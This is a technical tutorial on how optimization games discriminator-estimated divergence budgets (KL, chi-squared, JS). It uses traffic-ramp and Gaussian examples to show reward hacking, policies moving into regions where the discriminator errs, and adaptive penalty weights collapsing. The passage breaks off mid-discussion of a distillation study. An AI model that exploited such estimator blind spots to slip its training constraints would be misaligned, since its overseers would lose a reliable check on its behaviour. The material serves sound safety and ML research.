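# Gaming a learned divergence estimate used as an optimization constraint

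## What a divergence budget is and how a classifier measures it

Engineers often train a system to score as high as possible on some objective while keeping its behaviour close to that of a model they already trust. A divergence budget is the limit they set on how far the system's behaviour can move from that model's. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows why such a limit is useful, using a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a highway and an on-ramp with simulated human drivers. A training algorithm adjusts the self-driving cars' policy, the rule that maps what a car observes to what it does. The designers want short commutes, so they reward average vehicle speed, which correlates with short commutes as long as people drive normally. When the policy is trained on speed alone, a self-driving car stops on the ramp and stays there. The cars behind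 it cannot merge, so highway traffic flows freely and average speed rises, while the commutes of everyone on the ramp grow indefinitely.

Policies were scored by negative commute time, so higher is better. A policy that imitates human driving scored about −2,280, and the policy trained on speed alone scored about −57,380 (medians over five runs). Adding a penalty for moving away from the human-like policy raised the score to −1,150 at the penalty's best setting, which is better than the human-like policy and close to the −930 of a policy trained directly on commute time.

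The base distribution, Q, is the human-like policy's distribution of behaviour, and the optimized distribution, P, is the trained policy's. Keeping P near Q requires a measure of the distance between them, which nobody can calculate directly in the traffic case. The usual substitute is a discriminator, a classifier trained on samples from both distributions to tell them apart. Optimization moves P towards regions where the objective is high and the measured distance is low, which can include regions where the discriminator is wrong. The measured divergence then stays within budget while the true divergence, the value that the actual densities would give, exceeds it. This is called gaming, with no intent implied.

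### Why stay near the base at all

A designer who picks average speed as the goal has ordinary traffic in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues formalize this by defining a reward as a usable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations that the base policy visits. The definition puts no condition on other situations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation and find that it can be arbitrarily bad in situations the base policy never visits. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation observed in human traffic is no evidence about whether average speed still tracks the true reward once a car has done so.

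What "behaviour" means needs some care when decisions follow one another. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Suppose a moving car on the ramp stops permanently with probability 0.1% per step under the base policy and 1% under the optimized policy, with γ = 0.99. The two policies are nearly indistinguishable at any single step, but the car spends about 9% of its discounted time standing still under the base policy and about 50% under the optimized one.

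Laidlaw and colleagues found this effect in a simulator of diabetes care, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each decision left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also proved that a penalty on the step-by-step choices alone cannot in general guarantee that true reward improves. So for sequential decisions, P and Q are best read as occupancy measures, while for a system that produces one output at a time, such as an image, they are distributions over outputs.

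### Three divergences

*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) describes a family of divergences, each of which averages a convex function of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) over samples from Q. Three of them matter here. E_P stands for the average over samples from P.

Kullback–Leibler: KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ ln P(x)/Q(x) ]

Chi-squared: χ²(P‖Q) = E_P[ P(x)/Q(x) − 1 ]

Jensen–Shannon: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

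All three are zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. In the simplest version of the ramp, a car either merges or stops. Suppose it stops 1% of the time under Q and 50% of the time under P. The ratio P/Q is then 50 for stopping and 0.505 for merging, so KL is ½ ln 50 + ½ ln 0.505 = 1.61, and χ² is ½ · 49 + ½ · (−0.495) = 24.3. For JS, the mixture M stops 25.5% of the time. The KL divergences of P and Q from M are 0.137 and 0.249, and JS is half their sum, 0.193.

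These values use natural logarithms, so the KL and JS figures are in nats. Base-2 logarithms give bits instead, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Chi-squared contains no logarithm, so it has no such unit. Papers differ in which unit they use, and a budget of 10 nats is a good deal looser than a budget of 10 bits.

The next table repeats the calculation for a base policy that stops a hundred times less often, with P still stopping half the time.

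| Stopping rate under Q | KL, nats | KL, bits | χ² | JS, nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.61 | 2.33 | 24.3 | 0.193 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 5.64 | 2,499 | 0.215 |

KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio and χ² with the ratio itself, so χ² penalizes behaviour that is very rare under the base far more heavily than KL does. JS barely changes as the ratio grows. It can never exceed ln 2 (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026), and it approaches that limit once P and Q have little overlap.

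The order of the arguments also matters. Swapping P and Q in the 1% case lowers KL from 1.61 to 0.64 nats and χ² from 24.3 to 0.96. The order is easy to get wrong when copying a formula from the literature. The table of divergences in *f-GAN*, for example, gives a chi-squared formula with P in the denominator next to a generator function that puts Q there.

Laidlaw and colleagues favour χ² because it enters a guarantee. Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Then:

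gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²(P‖Q)) ]

With a correlation of r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. At χ² = 24.3, it has to rise by almost 3. The bound also requires that Q visit everything P visits. The formula uses the true χ², so the guarantee is worthless if the measured value is too low.

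To choose the size of a KL budget, it helps to think of KL as a measure of how selectively the base model's outputs are filtered. Suppose we draw many outputs from the base model, rank them by the objective, and keep only the best 1 in 1,024. The kept outputs follow a distribution P that is zero outside the top slice and 1,024 times the base density inside it, because all of the probability is now in that slice. Every output from P therefore has the same log ratio, ln 1,024, so the average is also ln 1,024, which is 6.93 nats or exactly 10 bits. Each additional bit of budget allows the kept fraction to be halved once more.

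More generally, making an event of base probability q certain uses at least log₂(1/q) bits of the budget. If the base model does something harmful once in 500 outputs, a 10-bit budget allows a policy that does it every time, since that uses only about 9 bits. The same selection of 1 in 1,024 gives a JS divergence of 0.689 nats, within 1% of its maximum, so JS is a poor unit for a budget of this size.

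### Constraint, penalty and the weight between them

There are two ways to write a budget into the training problem. As a constraint:

maximize J(P) subject to D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

Here J is the objective, D is whichever divergence the engineer chose, and ε is the budget. As a penalty:

maximize J(P) − λ · D(P‖Q)

The weight λ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty form suits gradient-based training, but it doesn't specify which λ corresponds to a given ε. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced the reinforcement learning method PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, point out that a single fixed weight rarely works across problems, or even throughout one training run. The traffic experiments show how narrow the useful range can be. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures, a weight of 0.00001 left the median score at −54,350, and 0.00004 gave the −1,150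 reported above. At 0.00002 the median looked fine, but scores varied enormously across runs.

The remedy is to adjust λ during training, from the measured divergence:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured divergence − ε))

where η is a small step size. When the reading exceeds ε the price rises, and otherwise it falls. The rule follows from writing the constrained problem as J(P) − λ · (D − ε), which the optimizer maximizes over P while λ moves so as to minimize it. The derivative with respect to λ is ε − D, so a step downhill adds a multiple of D − ε. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes the adjustment of PPO's KL weight in these terms, as a dual gradient step towards a desired KL.

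Most working versions multiply the weight instead of adding to it. Schulman and colleagues double λ when the reading is more than 1.5 times the target and halve it when the reading is below the target divided by 1.5. Between those thresholds λ stays the same, so a run can remain almost 50% over target indefinitely. If ε is a hard limit, a target of ε/1.5 or lower allows for this overshoot. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps the doubling rule but confines the weight to between 0.01 and 5, and once λ reaches 5 the rule can't restrain P any further. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses a gentler rule for language models, with a typical setting that changes the weight by at most 4% per update. Doubling the weight then takes at least 18 updates, and P can move considerably in that time. *PowerGenie* (2026), on the design of power-converter circuits,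 multiplies the weight by exp(α · (KL − target)), so the weight rises sharply after a large overshoot.

These rules measure distance from different points. Schulman and colleagues measure each new policy against the previous one to keep single updates small, but many permitted steps can add up to a large distance from the starting point. The language-model and circuit papers measure from a fixed initial model, which is what a divergence budget needs.

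The evidence that adaptive weights help is modest. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues' best adaptive setting scored 0.74 for reward and their best fixed weight scored 0.72, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. They say little about whether the divergence met its target, only that large misses were rare and that λ adjusted quickly.

There may also be no suitable λ. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a test on four gridworlds, which are small grid-shaped environments. The test checked whether any weight on a chi-squared occupancy penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and one that exploits the flawed reward. It used two kinds of policy in each gridworld, with ten runs for each of the eight combinations. Four combinations had no such weight in any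 run, and only one had it in all ten. In the failures, any weight high enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement, because a budget limits how far P goes without distinguishing good departures from bad ones.

### When nobody can compute the density

So far we have treated D as a known number, which it sometimes is. A language model assigns a probability to each response it writes, so a program can evaluate ln P(x)/Q(x) directly, without a discriminator. In other settings, at least one of the two densities can't be evaluated.

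The base may exist only as a pile of samples. Recorded trips by human drivers are an example: they show what people did and come with no formula for how likely each trip was. (In the traffic study, the base policy was itself a network trained to imitate a standard mathematical model of human driving, so "near human driving" meant near that imitation.)

A generator may also lack a computable density. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) discusses models that specify only a procedure for producing data, such as a climate simulator or a neural network that turns random noise into images. Drawing a sample takes one run, but computing the density of a given sample means finding all the noise inputs that lead to it and integrating over them, which is infeasible for a deep network.

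Occupancy measures raise a similar difficulty even when the policy is fully known. A program can look up the probability of each action in each state, but how often the policy reaches a state depends on how the environment responded to everything the policy did before. Laidlaw and colleagues state that divergences between occupancy measures have no closed form, so their training method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization, uses a discriminator to estimate them.

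### From a classifier to a divergence

Samples are still available in all these cases. Every divergence above depends only on the ratio P(x)/Q(x), so we only need to estimate that ratio, and a classifier can do this from the samples without estimating either density.

Collect equal numbers of samples from P and from Q. Train a discriminator with a real-valued output d(x), where large values mean "probably from P", to minimize the logistic loss, summed over the two classes:

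L(d) = E_P[ ln(1 + e^(−d(x))) ] + E_Q[ ln(1 + e^(d(x))) ]

Assume for now unlimited samples and a discriminator flexible enough to take any value at any x. Then each x presents a separate problem, and its contribution to the loss is

P(x) · ln(1 + e^(−d)) + Q(x) · ln(1 + e^d)

The derivative with respect to d is

[ −P(x) + Q(x) · e^d ] / (1 + e^d)

This is zero exactly when e^d = P(x)/Q(x). To the left of that point the derivative is negative and to the right it is positive, so the point is the minimum. The optimal output is therefore

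d(x) = ln P(x)/Q(x)

Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan reach the same result through Bayes' rule. If a sample is equally likely to come from P or Q, the odds that a given x came from P are P(x)/Q(x), and a classifier trained on logistic loss estimates the log of those odds.

Their version also covers unequal sample counts, which shift the optimal output by the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. With ten times as many base samples as optimized ones, every d(x) and any KL computed from it will be 2.3 nats too low unless the engineer adds the shift back.

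The loss itself carries information. At the optimum, 1 + e^(−d) equals (P + Q)/P and 1 + e^d equals (P + Q)/Q. Since P + Q is 2M, the minimum loss is

E_P[ ln 2M/P ] + E_Q[ ln 2M/Q ] = 2 ln 2 − KL(P‖M) − KL(Q‖M) = 2 ln 2 − 2 JS(P, Q)

In the ramp example, with stopping rates of 1% and 50%, the optimal outputs are d = 3.91 for stopping and d = −0.68 for merging. The minimum loss is 1.386 − 2 · 0.193 = 1.00. Averaging d over samples from P, half of which are stops, gives the KL of 1.61, and averaging e^d − 1 over the same samples gives the χ² of 24.3. These are called plug-in estimates because they put the discriminator's ratio into a divergence formula.

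The loss formula is best known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to train image generators. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random noise into outputs, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an output came from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between them: some steps improve the discriminator's classification, then a step changes the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, against an optimal discriminator, the generator is minimizing −ln 4 + 2 JS, which is the loss above with its sign reversed. (Their discriminator gives high values to data, so its log odds are ln Q/P, the negative of d.)

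With a divergence budget, the optimizer's policy or model takes the place of a GAN's generator, and the base distribution takes the place of the data. A GAN's generator is trained only to match the data, whereas the optimizer has an objective that pulls it away from the base distribution, and only the discriminator measures how far it has moved.

When P and Q are identical, JS is zero and the best possible loss is 2 ln 2 = 1.386. A discriminator that outputs d = 0 everywhere, which amounts to guessing, has the same loss. (Much software reports the average over all samples instead of the sum over the two classes, which makes this value 0.693.) A loss of 1.386 therefore means that the discriminator found no difference between P and Q. The λ rule treats this as a divergence of zero and reduces the penalty for moving further from Q, whether or not P has stayed near Q.

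## Reading the measured value: which way the error runs

Any discriminator's loss gives a bound on the divergence, however poor the discriminator is. The lowest loss that any discriminator can reach is 2 ln 2 − 2 JS(P, Q), so a trained discriminator's loss L is at least that large. Rearranging gives:

JS(P, Q) ≥ ln 2 − L/2

In the ramp example with stopping rates of 1% and 50%, the optimal loss of 1.00 gives the true JS of 0.193. A worse discriminator with a loss of 1.2 gives JS ≥ 0.093. A discriminator that only guesses gives JS ≥ 0, which is true for any two distributions.

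The measured value is a lower bound on the true divergence, so a value below the budget ε does not show that P is within budget. The true divergence could still be far larger. Showing that P is within budget requires an upper bound no larger than ε. A lower bound can only prove a violation, which it does when it exceeds ε.

Samples alone can't supply the missing upper bound. Suppose P often produces some behaviour that never appears in the base samples. Its probability under Q might be one in a million, or it might be zero, in which case KL and χ² are infinite. Ruling that out requires some knowledge of Q beyond the samples.

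### Lower bounds for KL and chi-squared

Nowozin and colleagues build on a result by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan that gives a lower bound for every divergence in their family. Let f be the convex function of P/Q whose average over Q is the divergence. A convex function lies on or above all of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope t is the line t·u − f*(t), where f*(t), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value that t·u − f(u) takes over all u. So f(u) ≥ t·u − f*(t) for every slope t. Now set u to P(x)/Q(x), let the slope be any function T(x), and average over Q:

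D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)]

The two sides are equal when T(x) is the slope of f at the true ratio. The bound on JS above is a special case, since Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan show that one choice of f turns this expression into the negative of the classifier's loss.

For KL, f(u) = u ln u and f*(t) = e^(t−1). Writing T as 1 + d gives

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[d] + 1 − E_Q[e^d]

with equality when d is the true log ratio. For chi-squared, f(u) = (u − 1)² and f*(t) = t + t²/4, so

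χ²(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[h] − E_Q[h + h²/4]

with equality when h = 2(P/Q − 1). A discriminator trained on logistic loss can supply h as 2(e^d − 1).

Nowozin and colleagues tried the method on fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of several, a problem small enough that they could compute the best achievable divergence numerically. The trained bound was below that value for all five divergences they tested, by about 1% for KL and chi-squared and by 10% in the worst case. That is a good result, but the conditions were easy. The data had one dimension, the model had two parameters, and no other objective pulled the model away from its target.

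KL has a second lower bound, due to Donsker and Varadhan:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T]

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train a network to maximize this expression to estimate mutual information, a KL divergence that measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. They point out that for any network output T, the expression is at least as tight as the first KL bound, because ln z never exceeds z − 1. Adding a constant to T also leaves the expression unchanged, because the constant cancels between the two terms. An uncorrected imbalance in sample counts therefore doesn't affect the Donsker–Varadhan value.

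The chi-squared bound can be freed from such offsets too. Shifting and rescaling h to make the bound as large as possible gives

χ²(P‖Q) ≥ (E_P[h] − E_Q[h])² / Var_Q(h)

where Var_Q is the variance over samples from Q. This version matters in practice, because the original can fall far below zero when the discriminator overstates a single ratio.

### What the shortfall consists of

The Donsker–Varadhan value falls short of the true KL by an amount that has a simple meaning. Take the base distribution and reweight it by the discriminator's output:

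Q_T(x) = Q(x) · e^T(x) / E_Q[e^T]

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If T is the true log ratio, Q_T is exactly P. For any other T, Q_T is the distribution that P would have to be for the discriminator's output to be correct. Taking logarithms gives

ln Q_T/Q = T − ln E_Q[e^T]

Averaging both sides over P puts the Donsker–Varadhan expression on the right. On the left, ln Q_T/Q equals ln P/Q − ln P/Q_T, so

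E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T] = KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖Q_T)

Belghazi and colleagues use this identity to prove the bound, which follows because KL(P‖Q_T) can't be negative. The measured value leaves out this term, which is the divergence between the actual P and the version of P that the discriminator's output implies.

In the ramp example, suppose the discriminator's output corresponds to a ratio of 10 for stopping and 1 for merging, where the correct ratios are 50 and 0.505. Reweighting Q by the discriminator's ratios gives an implied policy that stops 9% of the time, while the real policy stops 50% of the time. The measured value is 1.07 nats, and the divergence of the real policy from the implied one is 0.55 nats. Up to rounding, these add up to the true divergence of 1.61 nats.

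Training the discriminator moves Q_T towards P, which raises the measured value. The optimizer controls P and can lower the value either by bringing P closer to Q, as intended, or by moving P away from Q_T, towards behaviour that the discriminator describes badly. Lowering KL(P‖Q) by one nat reduces the measured value by the same amount as raising KL(P‖Q_T) by one nat. Nobody can correct the measured value by adding KL(P‖Q_T) back, because computing that term requires the density ratio that the discriminator was supposed to provide.

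Other divergences have a similar identity. Uehara, Sato and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective*, show that the shortfall of the general bound is an average over Q of the vertical gap, at the true ratio, between f and its tangent at the estimated ratio. For chi-squared this is just the mean squared error of the estimated ratio:

shortfall = E_Q[ (P/Q − e^d)² ]

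### Plug-in estimates can err either way

The plug-in estimates, E_P[d] for KL and E_P[e^d − 1] for chi-squared, are simpler and aren't bounds. The identity shows why. E_P[d] is the Donsker–Varadhan value with ln E_Q[e^d] added back, so

E_P[d] = KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖Q_d) + ln E_Q[e^d]

The middle term always lowers the estimate. The last term is zero for a perfect discriminator, because the true ratio has mean 1 under Q, but it can be positive or negative for an imperfect one.

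The same discriminator can overestimate some ratios and underestimate others. In this example, cars on the ramp can now merge, stop, or crawl at walking pace. The base policy merges 98% of the time and does each of the others 1% of the time. Stopping and crawling both block the ramp, so the average-speed objective rewards them equally. A policy that merges 50% of the time, stops 25%, and crawls 25% has a true ratio of 25 for both stopping and crawling. The discriminator gives 100 for stopping, which is four times too high, and 6.25 for crawling, which is a quarter of the true value. Its ratio for merging, 0.51, is correct.

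The table applies these outputs to that policy and to two others that also block the ramp half the time. The chi-squared bound is the rescaled version.

| Policy | True KL | Plug-in KL | Donsker–Varadhan | True χ² | Plug-in χ² | χ² bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops 25%, crawls 25% | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 11.8 | 25.8 | 6.5 |
| Stops 50% | 1.62 | 1.97 | 1.52 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 24.1 |
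| Crawls 50% | 1.62 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 24.3 | 2.4 | 0.03 |

For the mixed policy, the two errors cancel and the plug-in KL equals the true KL, so an engineer who checked the discriminator on that policy would have no reason to distrust it. If the budget is 1 nat, all three policies exceed it in true KL and score the same on the objective, but only the crawling policy has a plug-in value below 1. An optimizer that has to satisfy the measured constraint will therefore choose the crawling policy. The lower bounds correctly never exceed the true values, but they also rank the crawling policy as by far the closest to the base.

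The average of e^d over base samples should be 1, but in this example it is 1.56, which is a warning sign that the discriminator is wrong. An average of 1 would not prove the discriminator correct, because errors on different behaviours can cancel. It would only make the plug-in KL equal to the Donsker–Varadhan value, which is a lower bound on the true KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues use plug-in estimates in their training method. For a KL penalty they subtract λ · d(s, a) from the reward at every step, and for chi-squared they subtract a multiple of e^d, so the policy gains directly from reaching states where d is too low. They checked the discriminator in the diabetes simulator on a policy already trained this way, and its output tracked the exact log ratio closely. Plug-in estimates can evidently stay accurate under optimization, though this is one policy in one environment.

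Standard inequalities can bound KL from above in terms of chi-squared, but the computed bound can fall below the true KL if chi-squared is underestimated. *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation* (2022) lists one such inequality. A simple one is KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²), which holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. With the true χ² of 24.3, it correctly limits the crawling policy's KL to 3.2. With the plug-in χ² of 2.4, it gives 1.22, which is below the true KL of 1.62.

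### Errors that optimization seeks out

Even when nobody has tuned the policy against the discriminator, limited data and imperfect training will leave the measured value somewhat off. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error. Under their assumptions, the average error of the estimated ratio is at most a constant plus a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data.

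That average is taken over the base policy's visits, which may differ from those of the policy being optimized. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.1% under the base policy Q and 10% under the optimized policy P, so its true ratio is 100. A discriminator that estimates the ratio as 1 is off by 99, but this adds only about 0.1 to the average error over Q. A discriminator can therefore meet a reasonable guarantee on average error and still badly underestimate the ratio for a behaviour that optimization has made much more common.

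Choosing the policy with the lowest measured KL tends to select an underestimate, even when the errors are unbiased. Suppose 100 candidate policies perform equally well and all have a true KL of 1.62 nats. Each gets its own freshly trained discriminator, whose errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The 100 measured values will average close to 1.62, but the lowest will be around 0.87. With 10,000 candidates, the lowest will be around 0.46. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A new discriminator with independent errors would measure the chosen policy near 1.62, because the policy was selected for an error that the new discriminator doesn't share.

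Gradient-based optimization is usually worse than this because it doesn't depend on lucky draws. It computes which change in P lowers the measured value fastest and makes that change. Uehara and colleagues trained an image generator directly on a plug-in estimate and found that the estimate fell at most generator steps. They took this as a sign that the divergence was falling. But the ratio network was fixed during each step, so the estimate would also fall if the generator had moved to where the network was wrong. They note that the ratio becomes inaccurate as the generator changes, and they retrain the network in the next step.

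### Why a value comes out low

A low value may be correct. If it isn't, the cause may be too little training, too few samples, or a discriminator that can't represent or observe the difference. Each cause needs a different remedy.

An undertrained network could represent the true ratio, but its weights haven't yet reached the values that would do so. *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025) explains that a good network approximation exists when the log ratio is smooth enough, but that finding it is a non-convex problem, so training can settle on a poor solution. Liu and colleagues found undertraining in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, where the discriminator gets only a few updates for each round of policy training. The resulting policies visited states that the base policy never reaches, where the true ratio is infinite. Training the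 discriminator more substantially reduced those visits.

In the pandemic and diabetes simulators, however, Liu and colleagues found no such visits, and the discriminator's outputs were small for every policy. They say they can't tell whether the discriminator needed more training or was unable to capture rare events. Their count of unseen states includes only states where the discriminator's output is infinite, so a discriminator that misses unseen states would also produce a count of zero. A simple first check is to keep training the discriminator on the same data and watch the bound on fresh samples. If the bound rises, the earlier value was too low.

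Further training won't help if the discriminator can't represent the difference. Uehara and colleagues ended their ratio network with a function capped at 2 because training didn't work properly without a cap. A discriminator with that cap on its estimate of P/Q could never give a plug-in KL above ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a budget of 1 nat would never bind. Missing inputs have a similar effect. A discriminator that receives the positions but not the speeds of cars in a snapshot may be unable to distinguish a crawling car from one about to merge. At best it measures the divergence between two distributions of positions, which is never larger than the full divergence.

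Too few samples can make the value low because the discriminator can't learn the difference from them. More data of the same kind brings the value closer to the best the chosen network can do, which may still be well below the true divergence. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) points out that Belghazi and colleagues' analysis of how many samples their estimator needs leaves out this gap, called approximation error.

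A shortage of samples can also push the value up. The bounds hold for exact averages, but engineers use sample averages, so the name "lower bound" is slightly misleading. Suppose an engineer has a perfect discriminator for the ramp with stopping rates of 0.01% under Q and 50% under P, where the true KL is 3.91, and evaluates it on plenty of samples from P but only 1,000 from Q. About 90% of the time, the 1,000 base samples contain no stops, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives 4.61. With one stop, it gives 2.21. Over many such draws, the value averages about 4.37, which is still above the true KL. The first KL bound, E_P[d] + 1 − E_Q[e^d], doesn't have this bias because it contains no logarithm of an average, though a single draw can still come out too high.

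*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) traces the problem to the term E_Q[e^T], which can depend almost entirely on outputs too rare to appear in the sample. The paper proves that a lower bound computed from N base samples can't exceed about ln N if it is guaranteed to hold with high confidence for every pair of distributions. The evaluation samples must also be separate from the training samples, because a network that has memorized its training set can produce a large value on it even when P and Q are identical.

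The next table sums up the estimators for someone comparing a measured value with a budget. It assumes that the evaluation samples are fresh.

| Estimator | Is it a bound? | Which way it errs | What a value below the budget licenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JS: ln 2 − L/2 | Lower bound | Low, apart from sampling noise | Saying that this discriminator found no violation |
| KL: E_P[d] + 1 − E_Q[e^d] | Lower bound, also on average over samples | Low, apart from sampling noise | The same; a value clearly above the budget proves a violation |
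| KL: E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T] | Lower bound with exact averages | Low; can be high when base samples miss rare outputs | The same; a value above the budget needs a check on the sampling error first |
| χ²: E_P[h] − E_Q[h + h²/4] | Lower bound, also on average over samples | Low, and far below zero if one ratio is overstated | Very little until h has been rescaled |
| Plug-in KL: E_P[d] | No | Either way; optimization favours policies where it is low | Continuing to train, but no claim about the budget |
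| Plug-in χ²: E_P[e^d − 1] | No | Either way, with larger errors when ratios are large | Continuing to train, but no use in a guarantee that needs the true χ² |
| ln(1 + plug-in χ²), as a limit on KL | Only if the plug-in χ² is not too low | Either way | No claim about the budget without separate evidence that the χ² value is high enough |

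## Optimizing against a frozen discriminator

A discriminator learns from samples of one particular policy, and optimization then changes that policy. The engineer has to decide whether the discriminator should change with it. The simplest choice is to train it once and freeze it:

1. Optimize the policy for a short time, so that it differs somewhat from the base.
2. Draw samples from this early policy and from the base, and train the discriminator to tell them apart.
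3. Freeze the discriminator's weights.
4. Continue optimizing, with the average of d over the policy's current outputs as the measured KL.

Without the first step, the discriminator would compare the base with itself and learn d = 0 everywhere.

Freezing the discriminator saves money. The discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is as large as the language model being trained, so updating both means training two models instead of one. A frozen discriminator also needs base samples only once. The penalty on a given output stays the same throughout the run, which makes training more stable, since most reinforcement learning methods assume a fixed reward. Results are also reproducible, because two engineers with the same frozen discriminator will get the same d for the same output. They can therefore compare runs and penalty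 weights directly.

### A correct discriminator that goes out of date

A small example shows what can go wrong even if the discriminator is perfect. Let the base Q be a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, so an output x has two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The policy is the same distribution shifted to a mean m, which the optimizer can change. The objective is the average squared distance of the policy's outputs from the origin, which equals |m|² + 2.

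The early policy, P₀, has mean (1, 0). The log ratio of its density to the base density is

d(x) = −½[(x₁ − 1)² + x₂²] + ½[x₁² + x₂²] = x₁ − ½

Suppose the discriminator has learned exactly this function. Averaged over the early policy's outputs, it gives a measured KL of 1 − ½ = 0.5 nats. The true KL of a policy with mean m is ½|m|², which is also 0.5 for the early policy. The coordinate x₂ doesn't appear in d because it has the same distribution under P₀ and Q, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

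Now freeze d and let the optimizer move the mean.

| Policy mean | Objective | Measured KL | True KL | Plug-in χ² | True χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), the base | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), the early policy | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| (0, 4) | 18 | −0.5 | 8 | 0 | 8.9 million |
| (−3, 4) | 27 | −3.5 | 12.5 | −0.95 | 72 billion |

With a budget of 1 nat, the true constraint would keep the mean within 1.41 of the origin and the objective at or below 4. The measured constraint only requires the first coordinate of the mean to be at most 1.5, so the optimizer can move the second coordinate without limit. Moving the mean from (0, 4) to (−3, 4) raises the objective and lowers the estimated divergence, but increases the true KL by more than half.

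The discriminator has no training error here. It gives the correct log ratio between P₀ and Q at every point of the plane, but P₀ is no longer the policy. The shortfall identity from the previous section gives the size of the error, because the distribution implied by this discriminator is P₀:

measured KL = KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖P₀)

At (0, 4) this is 8 − 8.5 = −0.5. A frozen reading therefore falls whenever the policy's divergence from its earlier version grows by more than its divergence from the base. When the two grow equally, as in a move from (1, 0) to (1, 4), the reading doesn't change.

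The first and third rows of the table have the same measured KL. Since d depends only on x₁, its values have the same distribution at (0, 4) as under the base, so no average, histogram or other statistic of d can distinguish the two, although a classifier that used x₂ would label about 98% of samples correctly.

Real discriminators also make errors. In regions where a neural network was trained on neither base samples nor early-policy samples, its output depends on how it extrapolates, and optimization favors whichever of those regions have low values.

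### How the penalty weight collapses

The rule that adjusts λ from the measured divergence makes this worse. Suppose the additive version from the first section has a budget ε of 1 nat and a step size η of 0.1, and λ is 1.5 when the policy is at (0, 4). Each update changes λ by 0.1 · (−0.5 − 1) = −0.15. After ten updates, λ is zero and the constraint no longer affects training. It comes back only if the first coordinate of the mean rises above 1.5. The policy could move to (0, 40), where the true KL is 800 nats, without changing the measured divergence or λ.

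If the first update had used the true KL of 8, it would have raised λ to 2.2, which is enough to reverse the drift. Moving the mean a distance |m| from the origin adds |m|² to the objective and λ · ½|m|² to the penalty, so the policy does better by returning to the base whenever λ is above 2.

Changing the update rule doesn't solve the problem. Schulman and colleagues' rule halves λ whenever the reading is well under target, so λ would be about 0.0015 after ten updates. A minimum value for λ keeps the penalty active, but the penalty now pushes the policy the wrong way. At (0, 4), a small decrease in the first coordinate barely changes the objective but lowers the reading, so the penalty itself starts the move towards (−3, 4). Once the policy is there, a λ of 1.5 turns the reading of −3.5 into a bonus of 5.25. Counting negative readings as zero removes the bonus, but λ still falls by 0.1 per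 update and reaches zero after 15 updates.

### A frozen discriminator in language-model training

Chi and colleagues directly compared a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one in distillation, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model whose text they could collect but whose probabilities they couldn't see. The students were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers collected the teacher's responses to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The discriminator reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. It is trained to score the teacher's response above the student's response to the same prompt, and the student then learns by reinforcement learning to write responses with high scores.

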